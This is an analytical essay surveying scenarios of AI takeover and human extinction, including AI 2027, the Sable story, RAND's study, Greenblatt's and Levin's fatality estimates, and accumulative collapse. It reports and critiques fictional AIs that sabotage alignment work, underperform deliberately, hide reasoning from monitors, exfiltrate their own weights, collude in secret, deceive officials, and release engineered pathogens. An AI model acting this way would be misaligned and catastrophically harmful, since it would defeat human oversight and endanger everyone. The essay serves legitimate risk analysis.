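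Developers have their best chance of noticing a problem at this stage, since they can still run tests. OpenBrain's researchers find that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity show that it thinks about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. Someone leaks the researchers' memo to the press, and a joint committee of company and government representatives considers whether to stop using the system. But the probes sometimes raise false alarms and DeepCent is only two months behind, so the committee votes 6–4 to continue.

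Sable's developers never get a warning, unlike OpenBrain in the other story, which has one and doesn't act on it. An hour into the test, Sable is reasoning in a new internal language that the company's monitors can't interpret. It also deliberately leaves a famous mathematical problem unsolved to avoid attracting attention.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general problem as a gap between capability and control:

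G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI(t) is what AI systems can do at time t, and C_control(t) is the ability of developers and institutions to understand, restrict and interrupt those systems. Nobody has a common unit for measuring the two, so the formula is only shorthand. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a growing gap may still be safe if the safeguards started with enough margin, and that a constant gap may already be too wide.

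In a January 2026 follow-up to their scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for superhuman AI, but not their median forecast. They expected the scenario to unfold in much the same way if it began in 2030 or 2035, because its course depends more on how fast AI improves than on when it starts. They still considered very fast improvement highly plausible. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had moved slightly earlier.

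According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group has also proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent, and spreading power over more companies and countries. The delay would help if people used the extra years to get better at recognizing and stopping a system like Agent-4, but it would not in itself make a takeover any slower once it began.

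### Gaining access and securing power

Sable steals most of its access. Once corporate customers start using it, its copies smuggle out the file that contains the model and run it on 2,000 processors that the company doesn't control. Sable then secretly replaces the company's next public model with one it designed itself. Over the next two months, copies of this model earn money as remote workers, run scams and befriend isolated people. Such theft can happen as fast as data and money can move. It can leave traces, such as missing funds or processors doing work that nobody ordered, but these expose the theft only if someone is looking for them.

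Agent-4 has less need to steal, because OpenBrain has already put it in charge of cybersecurity. Agent-5 advises senior officials, who soon talk to it for hours a day. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. Its access grows as fast as people's trust in it, and the outward signs are good advice and a booming economy. Safety researchers who warn about it have predicted several disasters that never happened, so few people listen.

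Even with all this access, an AI might be vulnerable to people who could switch it off. By December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but it waits because people could probably still shut it down. It makes a secret pact with DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned, and each AI tells its own side that the other country is building terrifying weapons. The US military then overcomes its reluctance to take humans out of the loop. In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace deal under which both countries replace them with a jointly designed system, Consensus-1. The public sees the deal as the end of a frightening arms race, but it also removes the last rival that could have exposed or fought the AIs.

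Sable also sabotages other AI developers to hold back rivals, but it cannot reach some military laboratories because they have no connection to the outside world. It therefore arranges the release of an engineered disease that causes cancer, which weakens human control while leaving power stations and data centers intact. Treatment requires Sable's own public model to analyze each patient separately, and governments devote every suitable processor in the world to running it. The disease kills hundreds of millions of people, but the authorities blame a human researcher, so the disaster gives no useful warning of the AI behind it.

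In *AI 2027*, the AI becomes secure before it harms anyone on a large scale, whereas Sable harms people in order to become secure. Harming people first would cause an enormous number of deaths, but it would also give people a reason to fight back while they still could. Which order an AI would choose depends partly on whether it has rivals, because it can wait if no competitor is about to overtake it.

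### Running the world without people

AI depends on electricity, chips and machines that people maintain. The research group AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone too early would destroy the system that sustains it. Much of what engineers know about making chips has never been written down, and other organizations have struggled to copy it. An AI might believe it could do all this work itself, but unless it tested that belief first, it would be risking its survival on skills it had never used.

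Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organization METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated how long it would take AI to become self-sufficient in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI that could keep its machines running and keep increasing its numbers if every human died. She thinks it will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He puts the chance that it happens within 20 years at under 10 percent, and the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 percent.

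Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about what AI could do in the physical world. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are of little use today because the AI controlling them is poor, which better AI could fix. Lee thinks their hardware is also far behind, especially their hands, and that a robot that needs weekly repairs is uneconomical. He also doubts that AI would have the necessary know-how. If everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, he says, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies have a financial reason to train AI on such work, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could learn the rest by trial and error.

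Much depends on how fast manufacturing grows. If companies made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled production annually, they would reach a million a month in about ten years and 100 million a year in about thirteen. In *AI 2027*, production reaches a million a month at the end of 2028, a year after superintelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine Agent-5 converting existing factories, much as governments did in the Second World War, but with a superintelligence managing the whole process.

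Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a similar sequence, in which AI first directs human workers, then runs fully automated factories, and finally uses nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules). Forethought expects this industrial growth to start later than the growth in intelligence and to be slower at first.

Nanotechnology could greatly shorten the wait if an AI could skip straight to it. Sable develops its first molecular factories in about a week, and later versions may double in number every hour. Cotra thinks such a shortcut is hard to rule out, but Lee thinks it could require a new technology that takes decades to develop, even with a great deal of intelligent AI working on it.

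An AI would have trouble hiding ordinary factories, mines and robots. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that people would see a conventional robot economy and attack it before the AI could finish it. In the *AI 2027* scenario, people invest in the robot economy instead. The construction would alarm people only if they suspected its purpose, and by that point in the scenario most of the public trusts the AI.

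Cotra would like someone to track how many people the AI supply chain needs. She guesses that it needs tens of millions today. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI could rely on a small group of willing or coerced people and kill everyone else without full automation. Lee doubts that such a small group could be enough, because the remaining jobs would be scattered among mines, forests and telephone poles all over the world.

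An AI's need for human labor would protect people's lives only while that need lasted. It would not preserve their control, since an AI could keep people working for years after they had lost any say over what happened to them. The need would also restrain only an AI that acts to preserve itself, and a reckless or short-sighted system might cause a disaster that destroyed it too.

### Whether an AI could kill everyone

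In the *AI 2027* scenario, Consensus-1 runs out of room to expand without displacing people in early 2030. It builds around them for about three months, until they become too much of an obstacle. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons that spread unnoticed, and it activates them once they have infected almost everyone. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors in bunkers and submarines. The killing can be this fast because Consensus-1 has already controlled the factories, the media and the armed forces for months or years. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin and Kokotajlo dispute, among other things, whether people could defend themselves against such an attack.

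Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would probably kill people deliberately, and that its industry would kill them even if it didn't. Its power plants could overheat the planet, or its solar collectors could destroy crops and block out the sun. They don't say exactly how long this would take. The hourly doubling can't last long, since a single kilogram of machinery doubling every hour would outweigh the Earth in less than four days. In their account, the limit on growth is how quickly the machines can get rid of heat, and a superintelligence that boiled the oceans to get rid of it faster would kill people in the process.

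Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether less exotic means would be enough. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in 2025, and Vermeer described the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and looked for a counterexample. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They didn't count the collapse of civilization as extinction if anybody survived to rebuild the population.

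They examined three possible means:

- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and spread out for the explosions to kill them all. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all farmland. Most deaths could come quickly, but some people would probably survive.
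- **Pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. A combination of diseases might kill nearly everyone, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them afterward.
- **Geoengineering.** Ordinary global warming would leave places where people could live, such as the poles. Some industrial gases trap far more heat and last for centuries or longer. Enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI would have to organize the production of hundreds of millions of tons while hiding it from international monitors.

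The second of these shows how much harder extinction is than mass death. To reduce eight billion people to 4,000, a disease would have to kill about 99.99995 percent of them. Going from 99 percent to that figure adds only about 1 percent to the death toll but could take most of the time and effort, because the survivors would be the hardest to reach.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes passages from the RAND report in which the team says it could not determine whether pathogens are a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out. The team calls geoengineering a true extinction threat, but finds it unclear what AI would contribute. It also notes that an attacker could combine methods, for example by using nuclear weapons on communities that had escaped a disease, and that a small surviving population might die out in a later natural disaster,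 possibly long after the attack.

Vermeer and colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without people. They expected that today's AI would probably lose its power supply and data centers once enough people had died. All four requirements could serve as warning signs, though some are easier to observe. Robots that maintain power stations are hard to miss, and auditors can check which systems an AI has access to. A hidden goal is much harder to find, and an AI that was good at deception would also be good at concealing that ability.

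Critics of the study objected that it tested the wrong threshold, because an AI could take control without killing everyone and would then have no need to hurry. Conquerors seldom kill most of the people they conquer. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the population. An AI that gained power with similarly limited violence could then cause extinction by any means it chose, over decades or centuries. The critics also asked why a superintelligence would confine itself to the three methods that RAND's researchers had thought of.

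Vermeer and colleagues make a good case that none of these methods would easily kill everyone while governments and isolated communities could still resist, and that extinction would need a long follow-up even after a devastating first attack. They have not ruled out other methods, because failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists. The critics have shown that continued resistance can't be taken for granted, since an AI might remove it first, but not that an AI would be able to do so or would then want everyone dead.

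The two positions are closer than they look, because RAND's requirements already include control over physical systems and independence from human labor, and an AI with both would already have much of the power a takeover requires. But the critics' argument also weakens the case that extinction would be quick, because an AI in no hurry could kill people in a day or let them die out over generations, and we can't predict which it would do from its power alone.

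### Six conditions for a fast catastrophe

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, approaches the question of speed more formally. He calls a step fast if it takes between a few minutes and a couple of weeks, and slow if it takes months or years. His chain has six conditions, which he labels T1 to T6:

1. **T1:** A superintelligent agent exists.
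2. **T2:** It either has the knowledge it needs for a catastrophe already (T2a) or lacks some of it (T2b).
3. **T3:** If it lacks some, it acquires the rest quickly (T3a) or slowly (T3b).
4. **T4:** It turns its knowledge into control over something that could cause a catastrophe, quickly (T4a) or slowly (T4b).
5. **T5:** Knowledge and control together make it competent to carry the catastrophe out.
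6. **T6:** It misuses that competence quickly (T6a), eventually (T6b) or never (T6c).

A fast catastrophe follows if

T1 ∧ (T2a ∨ (T2b ∧ T3a)) ∧ T4a ∧ T5 ∧ T6a

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Luuk presents this as one sufficient set of conditions. A catastrophe could still happen slowly, or by accident. People who disagree about a fast takeover can use the chain to find out which link they disagree about.

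Luuk distinguishes three cases. In the first, a dangerous system already exists and is protected only by a narrow authorization step. In the second, the decisive steps are all digital, so an AI can test ideas and gain control at the speed of computers. In the third, the AI has to invent something physical, and T3a usually fails because experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. Luuk's example is drug development, where making a compound takes days or weeks, toxicity tests take weeks or months, and clinical trials take years.

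He models intelligence as the ability to choose which idea to test. Let r be the share of available ideas that would work, and let β be the probability that an agent picks the best one instead of guessing at random. The chance that its next test succeeds is then

π(β) = β + (1 − β) × r

Suppose one idea in ten works. A superintelligent agent with β = 0.9 succeeds in 91 percent of its tests, and an ordinary one with β = 0.1 succeeds in 19 percent, so the superintelligent agent is 4.8 times as fast. If a project needs 20 successive discoveries, the superintelligent agent will take about 22 minutes on average when each test takes a minute, and about 22 months when each test takes a month. With month-long tests, the ordinary agent would need almost nine years. Superintelligence therefore saves about seven years, but 22 months still isn't fast by Luuk's definition.

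Luuk's simulations show the same pattern. He gave artificial agents a collection of ideas to test, some of which they could try only after confirming others. Even an agent that always chose the best available idea needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when they were a hundred times quicker. Adding compulsory approval steps to the digital version cut the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because waiting took up a larger share of the superintelligent agent's time than of the ordinary agent's.

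The model supports the claim that slow tests slow everyone down, but partly because it assumes that agents test one idea at a time and that intelligence doesn't make a test shorter or more informative. A real superintelligence might run thousands of experiments at once, or design one that answered ten questions. The speed advantage can't exceed the ratio of the two β values, which is nine in this example, but that limit depends on the β Luuk chose for the ordinary agent. If that β were 0.01, the limit would be 90.

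Luuk considers the objection that a superintelligence could work things out by pure reasoning, and answers that even excellent theories need confirmation. His example is the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the prediction was correct all along and an AI willing to take a risk could have acted on it without waiting. An AI like Consensus-1, which prioritizes reliable success above all, would have more reason to run the tests.

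He accepts that digital routes are an exception. An AI that only needs to move money or take over cloud servers can learn from thousands of failed attempts in an hour, and may finish before anyone responds. Requiring independent approvals and physical keys would slow it down, but companies have a commercial reason to remove such delays.

The race ending of *AI 2027* is a slow catastrophe by Luuk's definition, because more than two years pass between the arrival of superintelligence and the killing. The delay comes from building the robot economy and from the AI's decision to wait, both of which are over before the attack begins. Physical limits can therefore lengthen a takeover without lengthening the part that people recognize as a takeover.

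Humans could lose control very quickly if an AI acted through computer systems, but killing everyone would still require physical means. The quickest way to do great physical harm from a computer would be to seize existing weapons, and Vermeer and colleagues found that even using the world's entire nuclear arsenal would probably leave survivors. To kill everyone within hours, an AI would need to have built and distributed the means beforehand.

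## How many people would die after a takeover

An AI could take over without killing everyone, as critics of the RAND study pointed out, and a reckless AI that never took over could release a disease that killed everyone. The chance of a takeover and the chance of extinction therefore need separate estimates.

People who give a single probability of "doom" often leave it unclear which event they mean. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a small online poll from December 2025, 21 people picked the mildest outcome they would call doom, and about 80 percent did not count disempowerment. The median answer was 15 percent for a mass loss of life and 15 percent for disempowerment without a mass loss of life. Someone who held both medians could report a p(doom) of 15 or 30 percent, depending on whether they counted disempowerment. At most a dozen people answered the probability questions, so the poll is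 better evidence that the term is unclear than of how large the risk is.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt estimated the death toll in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in 2025 by the AI safety organization Redwood Research. If a takeover happens, he expects about 50 percent of living people to die, averaged over all the ways it could go, and puts the chance of extinction at about 25 percent. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

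He defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, other than through bargains with humans that the AIs mostly keep. He counts it as death if an AI changes someone without consent into a completely different person, or copies someone's brain into a computer (an "upload") in a way the person would reject on reflection. Extinction means that every human is dead within 300 years because of the takeover. His 25 percent therefore includes extinction over ten generations as well as extinction in one night.

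He considers three causes of death.

| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Side effects of industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| Killing to gain or keep power | – | 5% | 25% |
| An active wish to kill or alter people | 8% | 4% | – |

The figures for killing to gain or keep power assume that industrial expansion has not already caused extinction.

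Industrial expansion is the largest cause of death in Greenblatt's estimate. As in Yudkowsky and Soares's account, an AI's unrestrained industry could kill people as a by-product. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85 percent chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that a slight motive would not be enough. That gives people a 0.85 × 0.8 = 68 percent chance of being safe from this. He raises the estimate to about 75 percent because some AIs might have a much stronger motive and others might not want to expand fast.

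An AI could actively want to kill people because of its training, which features humans so heavily that it might end up with strange preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks an AI would probably settle on less specific goals once it reflected on its goals. He also mentions threats, in which someone harms humans to pressure a third party that cares about them.

To combine the causes, he takes a 25 percent chance that everyone dies and assumes that 35 percent of people die on average in the other 75 percent of cases:

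0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

The total roughly follows from the parts. The three chances of extinction add up to 24 percent, or combine to between 22 and 23 percent if the causes are independent. A person would have a 70 percent chance of surviving the expansion and a 75 percent chance of surviving the seizure of power. If another 7 percent of people on average died because of active wishes to kill, the chance of surviving all three would be 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.93, or about 49 percent.

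The inputs are uncertain. In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt later raised the chance that expansion would kill more than half of humanity to about 35 percent, and put the chance of something "effectively like extinction" at about 25 percent. If the 25 percent also covers expansion alone, the overall chance of extinction rises to about 32 percent.

### What slight concern for humans could prevent

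Once an AI is secure in power, it gives up very little by keeping people alive. Greenblatt expects that doing so would probably delay the industrial expansion by less than a month, and almost certainly by less than a year. During a delay, some distant galaxies move out of reach because the universe is expanding, but he puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually use. Keeping people only as uploads might take a trillionth of those resources.

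Sparing people during a takeover could require an AI to give up far more than sparing them afterward. Suppose it calculates that killing half of humanity would raise its chance of success from 90 to 91 percent. Not killing them would then mean giving up a hundredth of what it hopes to gain, which is ten million times as much as a billionth. An AI willing to give up only a millionth of its resources for humans would protect them from its factories, but it would still kill half of them to raise its chance of success.

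Even during the expansion, an AI's slight concern for humans might not be enough to save them. An impatient AI might be very unwilling to accept a month's delay, although it would also have less reason to attempt a slow takeover and more reason to accept a deal with humans. Several AIs in an industrial race might each decide not to stop to protect people because they could lose their share. An AI might also neglect to protect people, as human organizations seldom do well at tiny goals unrelated to their main work. If slight concern did keep people alive, they might be living in shelters on a planet whose oceans had boiled away.

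An AI might keep humans alive because of its own preferences or because of trade. For example, aliens it met later might reward it for doing so. Greenblatt also considers acausal trade, in which agents that never communicate cooperate because each can predict what the other would do. In the discussion under the notes, he put the chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons at about 35 percent, and the chance that trade would give them enough incentive at about 75 percent if they take acausal trade seriously. If the two were independent, the chance that at least one applies would be 84 percent. The actual figure would be lower because he accepts that they are correlated, and because AIs might not take acausal trade seriously.

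One commenter objected that caring slightly about something does not mean devoting a small amount of resources to it. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than giving 1 percent of the pantry to apples. If saving the Earth requires an AI to give up one galaxy, it loses only a billionth of its resources, but that is still a hundred billion stars, and it may always have a better use for them. Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he means a willingness to give up a small fraction of one's resources, however much that fraction could buy. He thinks people often care in this way, since even fairly utilitarian people would probably not exterminate aliens to gain a galaxy.

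In his reply, he clarifies the claim but doesn't show that AIs would have this kind of concern, and much of his estimate depends on their having it. If an AI instead chose the best use for each block of matter separately, supporting humans might never be the best use, and industrial expansion would kill nearly all of them.

### Why a weaker AI might kill more people

A very powerful AI could secure its victory without hurting many people. Against a weaker one, humans could launch missiles, sabotage its data centers or build a competing AI. Greenblatt therefore thinks that less powerful AIs would probably kill a larger share of humanity. They might also win only partial control and then kill most people to keep it. Failed takeover attempts could kill more people, and the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely one of them would benefit from something like a pandemic.

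*Quick polls on AGI doom* gives another reason to fear weaker systems. Companies usually retire a model soon after releasing it, so a model that expected to be shut down might attempt a violent takeover despite poor odds. A model that had escaped could wait, improve itself and take over more quietly.

An AI might instead spare people to keep human allies, and a weak AI is more likely to need human workers to run its power plants. Greenblatt also points out that human coups are surprisingly bloodless. Critics commenting on his notes answered that coup leaders need a population to govern, while an AI does not. He replied that mass killing can still be bad strategy. In the *AI 2027* scenario, for example, killing many people earlier would have provoked a stronger response, and by the time the AI did kill them, it no longer needed to.

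He also asked what an AI would gain by killing 90 percent of people instead of 30 percent. Destroying armies and governments might bring most of the advantage, and killing farmers as well would add little. Another participant suggested that an AI could take over by provoking a nuclear war. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

### The case that nearly everyone dies

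Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI indifferent to humans would destroy them. It could burn the biosphere for energy as well as taking the sun's energy. If it enclosed the sun to capture its light, the Earth would freeze. Humans who had built one superintelligence could build another, and Soares thinks the AI would find it easier to take the humans apart than to watch them forever.

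He considers the reply that people haven't killed all the cows. He answers that horses became much rarer once cars replaced them, and that the remaining horses exist because some people like them. Humans would be safe if an AI liked having them around. But he thinks getting it to care about them even a little, in a way that lasted as it grew more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

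The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that billions of deaths were plausible, but with a probability closer to 50 percent than to 99. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more than that on protecting nature or honoring gods they doubt exist. Christiano argued that with so little to gain, even a faint preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources.

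He thought conflict between AIs was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Expanding two days sooner hardly matters to AIs as a group, but it could decide which of them wins a war. Weak AIs might also kill people to carry out threats, and some AIs might dislike humans or want to use the Earth for a giant data center. He considered complete indifference possible but less likely than any of these.

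Soares answered that he did not expect long fights over resources, because a single AI would probably gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, the cause of death that worried Christiano most would largely disappear, and human survival would depend even more on whether that one AI cared about people at all. Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But he expected such an AI to build an improved imitation of humans, which he counts as killing the originals.

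The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as death and partly about how easily some concern for humans could arise by accident. Soares makes a strong case that total indifference would be fatal, but he says this alone doesn't show that everyone will probably die. That conclusion also requires the AI to care less than a billionth as much about people as about everything else, and he refers to arguments for this without making them. Christiano shows how little concern would be enough for people to survive, though his evidence comes from humans, whose minds may be a poor guide to an AI's.

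Greenblatt, who also took part in this earlier discussion, first estimated a 50 percent chance that an AI would kill more than 99 percent of people if it took over. He later lowered this to about 20 percent, and his estimates have since risen. These are one person's changing judgments, so a difference of ten points between two of them means little.

### Levin's case for all or nothing

An average of 50 percent dead could describe a takeover that is certain to kill half of humanity, or one with an even chance of killing everyone or no one. In a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, Levin argued that the second is closer to the truth. He gives a 29 percent chance that superintelligence causes extinction or leaves only a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills less than 1 percent.

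One of his reasons is that humans would fight back. People who saw the oceans about to boil would resist desperately, and either they would defeat the AI in time or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. He thinks there are few situations in which an AI would kill billions of people and then tolerate the rest. This argument is most convincing if the AI is only somewhat stronger than humanity. A much stronger one could disarm the survivors, and Christiano guessed that even a moderately advanced civilization could protect itself from humans using less than a trillionth of its resources.

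Levin also argues that deaths can stay low while defenses hold, then jump when they fail. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and then deaths can rise more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses, and then massacres follow. These examples show why a death toll might jump suddenly, but not why it would reach 100 percent. A tenfold increase could take it from half a percent to 5 percent, and many people have survived both pandemics and genocides.

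His third argument is that a superintelligence is unlikely to have just enough power to kill half of humanity. Within decades of Hiroshima, humans had enough weapons to destroy city centers tens of thousands of times over, and a superintelligence could likewise acquire far more destructive power than it needed to kill everyone. But the nuclear powers have never used most of the weapons they built, so the death toll depends on an AI's goals as well as its capabilities.

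Finally, Levin doubts that a rogue AI would be as rational as Greenblatt's cost calculations assume. Today's systems often misbehave when they slip into a deluded or malicious persona, and a superintelligence in that state might kill everyone even if doing so badly harmed its own interests. It might also fail and leave a few billion people alive, so the death toll would again fall between the extremes.

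Levin says his figures imply that about 89 percent of people would die, given a takeover. This is not directly comparable with his 29 percent, which covers all outcomes, including those in which humans keep control. The 89 percent follows if the middle outcomes kill half of humanity on average and every outcome with more than 1 percent dead is a takeover:

(29 + 0.5 × 8) / (29 + 8) = 33/37 ≈ 89 percent

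It also requires that none of the remaining 63 percentage points are takeovers. If 20 of them were takeovers in which hardly anyone died, the result would be 33/57, or 58 percent, not far above Greenblatt's estimate. So the large gap between the two men's estimates may come more from disagreement about whether a nearly bloodless takeover is possible than about how lethal a violent one would be.

Other forecasters expect more outcomes in the middle. In the *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), 309 Metaculus forecasters gave a combined 30 percent chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, would reduce the population by at least 95 percent. The series defines a catastrophe as a loss of at least 10 percent of the population within five years. Levin's figures imply about 78 percent (29/37) for a similar question. However, the Metaculus question includes disasters without a takeover, and it may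 not be settled until 2101.

### The airliner analogy

Levin compares a takeover to an airliner accident to illustrate the narrow target. He writes that most accidents kill nobody and that about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle produce forces that kill only half the people.

The American records support him on the facts. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) studied 568 airline accidents from 1983 to 2000 in *Survivability of Accidents Involving Part 121 U.S. Air Carrier Operations* (2001). Only 71 of them killed anyone on board. More than 80 percent of the occupants survived in 528 accidents, at most 20 percent survived in 34, and only six accidents fell in between. The NTSB's list *Accidents Involving Passenger Fatalities* covers 49 cases from 1982 to 2009. Of these, 23 killed every passenger and only five killed between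 20 and 80 percent. Eight of the 49 were bombings, hijackings or other attacks, six of which killed every passenger. Without the attacks, 17 of 41 accidents killed every passenger.

Intermediate survival rates are more common in serious accidents. The NTSB looked separately at 26 accidents that involved fire, major damage and at least one serious injury or death. In five of them (19 percent), between about 20 and 80 percent of the occupants survived.

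A bigger problem with the analogy is that everyone on a plane is in the same crash, while humanity lives on several continents. Of the 2,739 people in those 26 serious accidents, 44 percent died, even though few of the accidents killed close to half of the people aboard. A takeover could also kill an intermediate share of humanity if it destroyed some cities and spared others. The analogy fits best when a single cause reaches everyone at once, such as a planet too hot to live on, and it fits a war badly.

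### What the two distributions imply

Whether deaths cluster at the extremes affects how many people could be saved by making a takeover less deadly. With eight billion people alive, Greenblatt's original figures imply about 4.1 billion expected deaths given a takeover, roughly 2 billion from the chance of extinction and 2.1 billion from takeovers that leave survivors. On Levin's figures, about 6.3 billion expected deaths come from extinction or near-extinction and only 0.9 billion from outcomes in the middle.

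Suppose food stocks and medical supplies would cut deaths by a fifth in any takeover with many survivors, but would make no difference in the worst cases. They would then save an expected 420 million lives on Greenblatt's figures and about 170 million on Levin's. They would save nobody if every takeover killed either everyone or no one, but Levin's distribution is less extreme than that, so even on his figures they could save more people than live in most countries.

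Clustering also makes it more valuable to shift an outcome from one extreme to the other. If defenses either hold or fail completely, strengthening them slightly will usually change nothing but will occasionally save almost everyone. Moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to an outcome with hardly any deaths would save an expected 80 million people. On Levin's view, a protective measure is therefore worth most if it might keep a society's defenses from failing at all, and much less if it only reduces the damage after they fail.

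## How a gradual collapse would unfold

An AI catastrophe could happen without a takeover. Many AI systems, each doing roughly what its owners asked, could weaken a society until it broke down. They could also do so much of its work that people no longer had any say in how it ran. Breakdown and loss of influence are different dangers, though writers often treat them as one, because a society that has stopped needing people may still work very well.

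### How small harms could add up

Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, small harms build up until a shock causes a permanent collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

She breaks the process into four steps:

1. **Disturbance.** Something goes wrong in one place, such as a bug in an AI model or an error in a trading system.
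2. **Spread.** The effects reach other systems that depend on the one that failed.
3. **Amplification.** The damage grows, either because other systems build on the faulty output or because the effects loop back and make the original problem worse.
4. **Abrupt transition.** Past some threshold, a small further push changes the whole system, as when glass shatters under rising pressure.

Power grids already fail in cascades, when the loss of one station overloads others. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes a food system that relies on AI for irrigation, pest control and logistics. A failure in one part could spread quickly through the rest, and a biased model could skew the results of every other model that used its output.

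Kasirzadeh follows these steps through the economy, politics and the military. In the economy, AI replaces routine mental work, and most of the gains go to people who already have the resources to adapt. In politics, AI helps governments watch their citizens. Citizens resist, and governments respond by watching them more closely. In the military, AI changes how states treat their rivals and which technologies they rush to develop. Trouble in one area can cause trouble in the others. For example, job losses might lead to unrest, and a frightened government might respond with more surveillance.

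In the accumulative case, each AI system affects only part of society, unlike the single, unconstrained superintelligence of the decisive case, which reaches into every system. Society can correct many of the early problems, but it gradually loses that ability as the damage builds up.

### The "perfect storm" of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement.

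In this world, fabricated evidence is so common that rational public debate is nearly impossible. Criminals hijack refrigerators and other household devices to attack power grids and communication networks. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies as well as dictatorships monitor their citizens, many of whom censor themselves for fear of being watched. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a universal basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes needed to pay for it. The richest 0.1 percent own over 70 percent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centered one, with competing digital currencies.

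Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity. Financial markets, already unstable because of AI-driven manipulation, collapse, and riots follow. After years of deepfakes and propaganda, people are too divided and distrustful to help restore order. Small errors in AI systems become large ones in the chaos, and healthcare and communications fail too. Governments are too busy at home to organize a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends with irreversible collapse a serious possibility.

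The scenario shows how familiar problems could make a disaster worse, but not that they would determine the outcome. Kasirzadeh hypothesizes that even a modest shock could bring down a sufficiently fragile society. But the shock in her example, an attack on three continents' electricity, would be a disaster for a healthy society too. To judge how much the earlier harms contributed, we'd need to know what the same attack would have done without them.

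*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models how earlier damage could make the difference, although it deals with human skills instead of power grids. People maintain their capacity to adapt by exploring problems themselves, and they do less of this when AI does it for them. A simple equation that behaves like the model is

dz/dt = 4s z²(1 − z) − (1 − s)z

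where z is people's capacity to adapt, from 0 to 1, and s is the share of exploration they still do themselves. The numbers are only illustrative, but they give the following results.

| Exploration people still do | Capacity they can sustain | Level below which capacity collapses |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 93% | 7% |
| 60% | 79% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Under 50% | 0% | Collapses from any level |

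If a shock briefly cuts capacity to 15 percent, people who still do 80 percent of the exploration will recover, but people who do 60 percent won't, even though their capacity before the shock was only 14 points lower. So a slow decline can end in a sudden collapse, at least mathematically. Nobody has shown that a real society has such a threshold, or where it would be.

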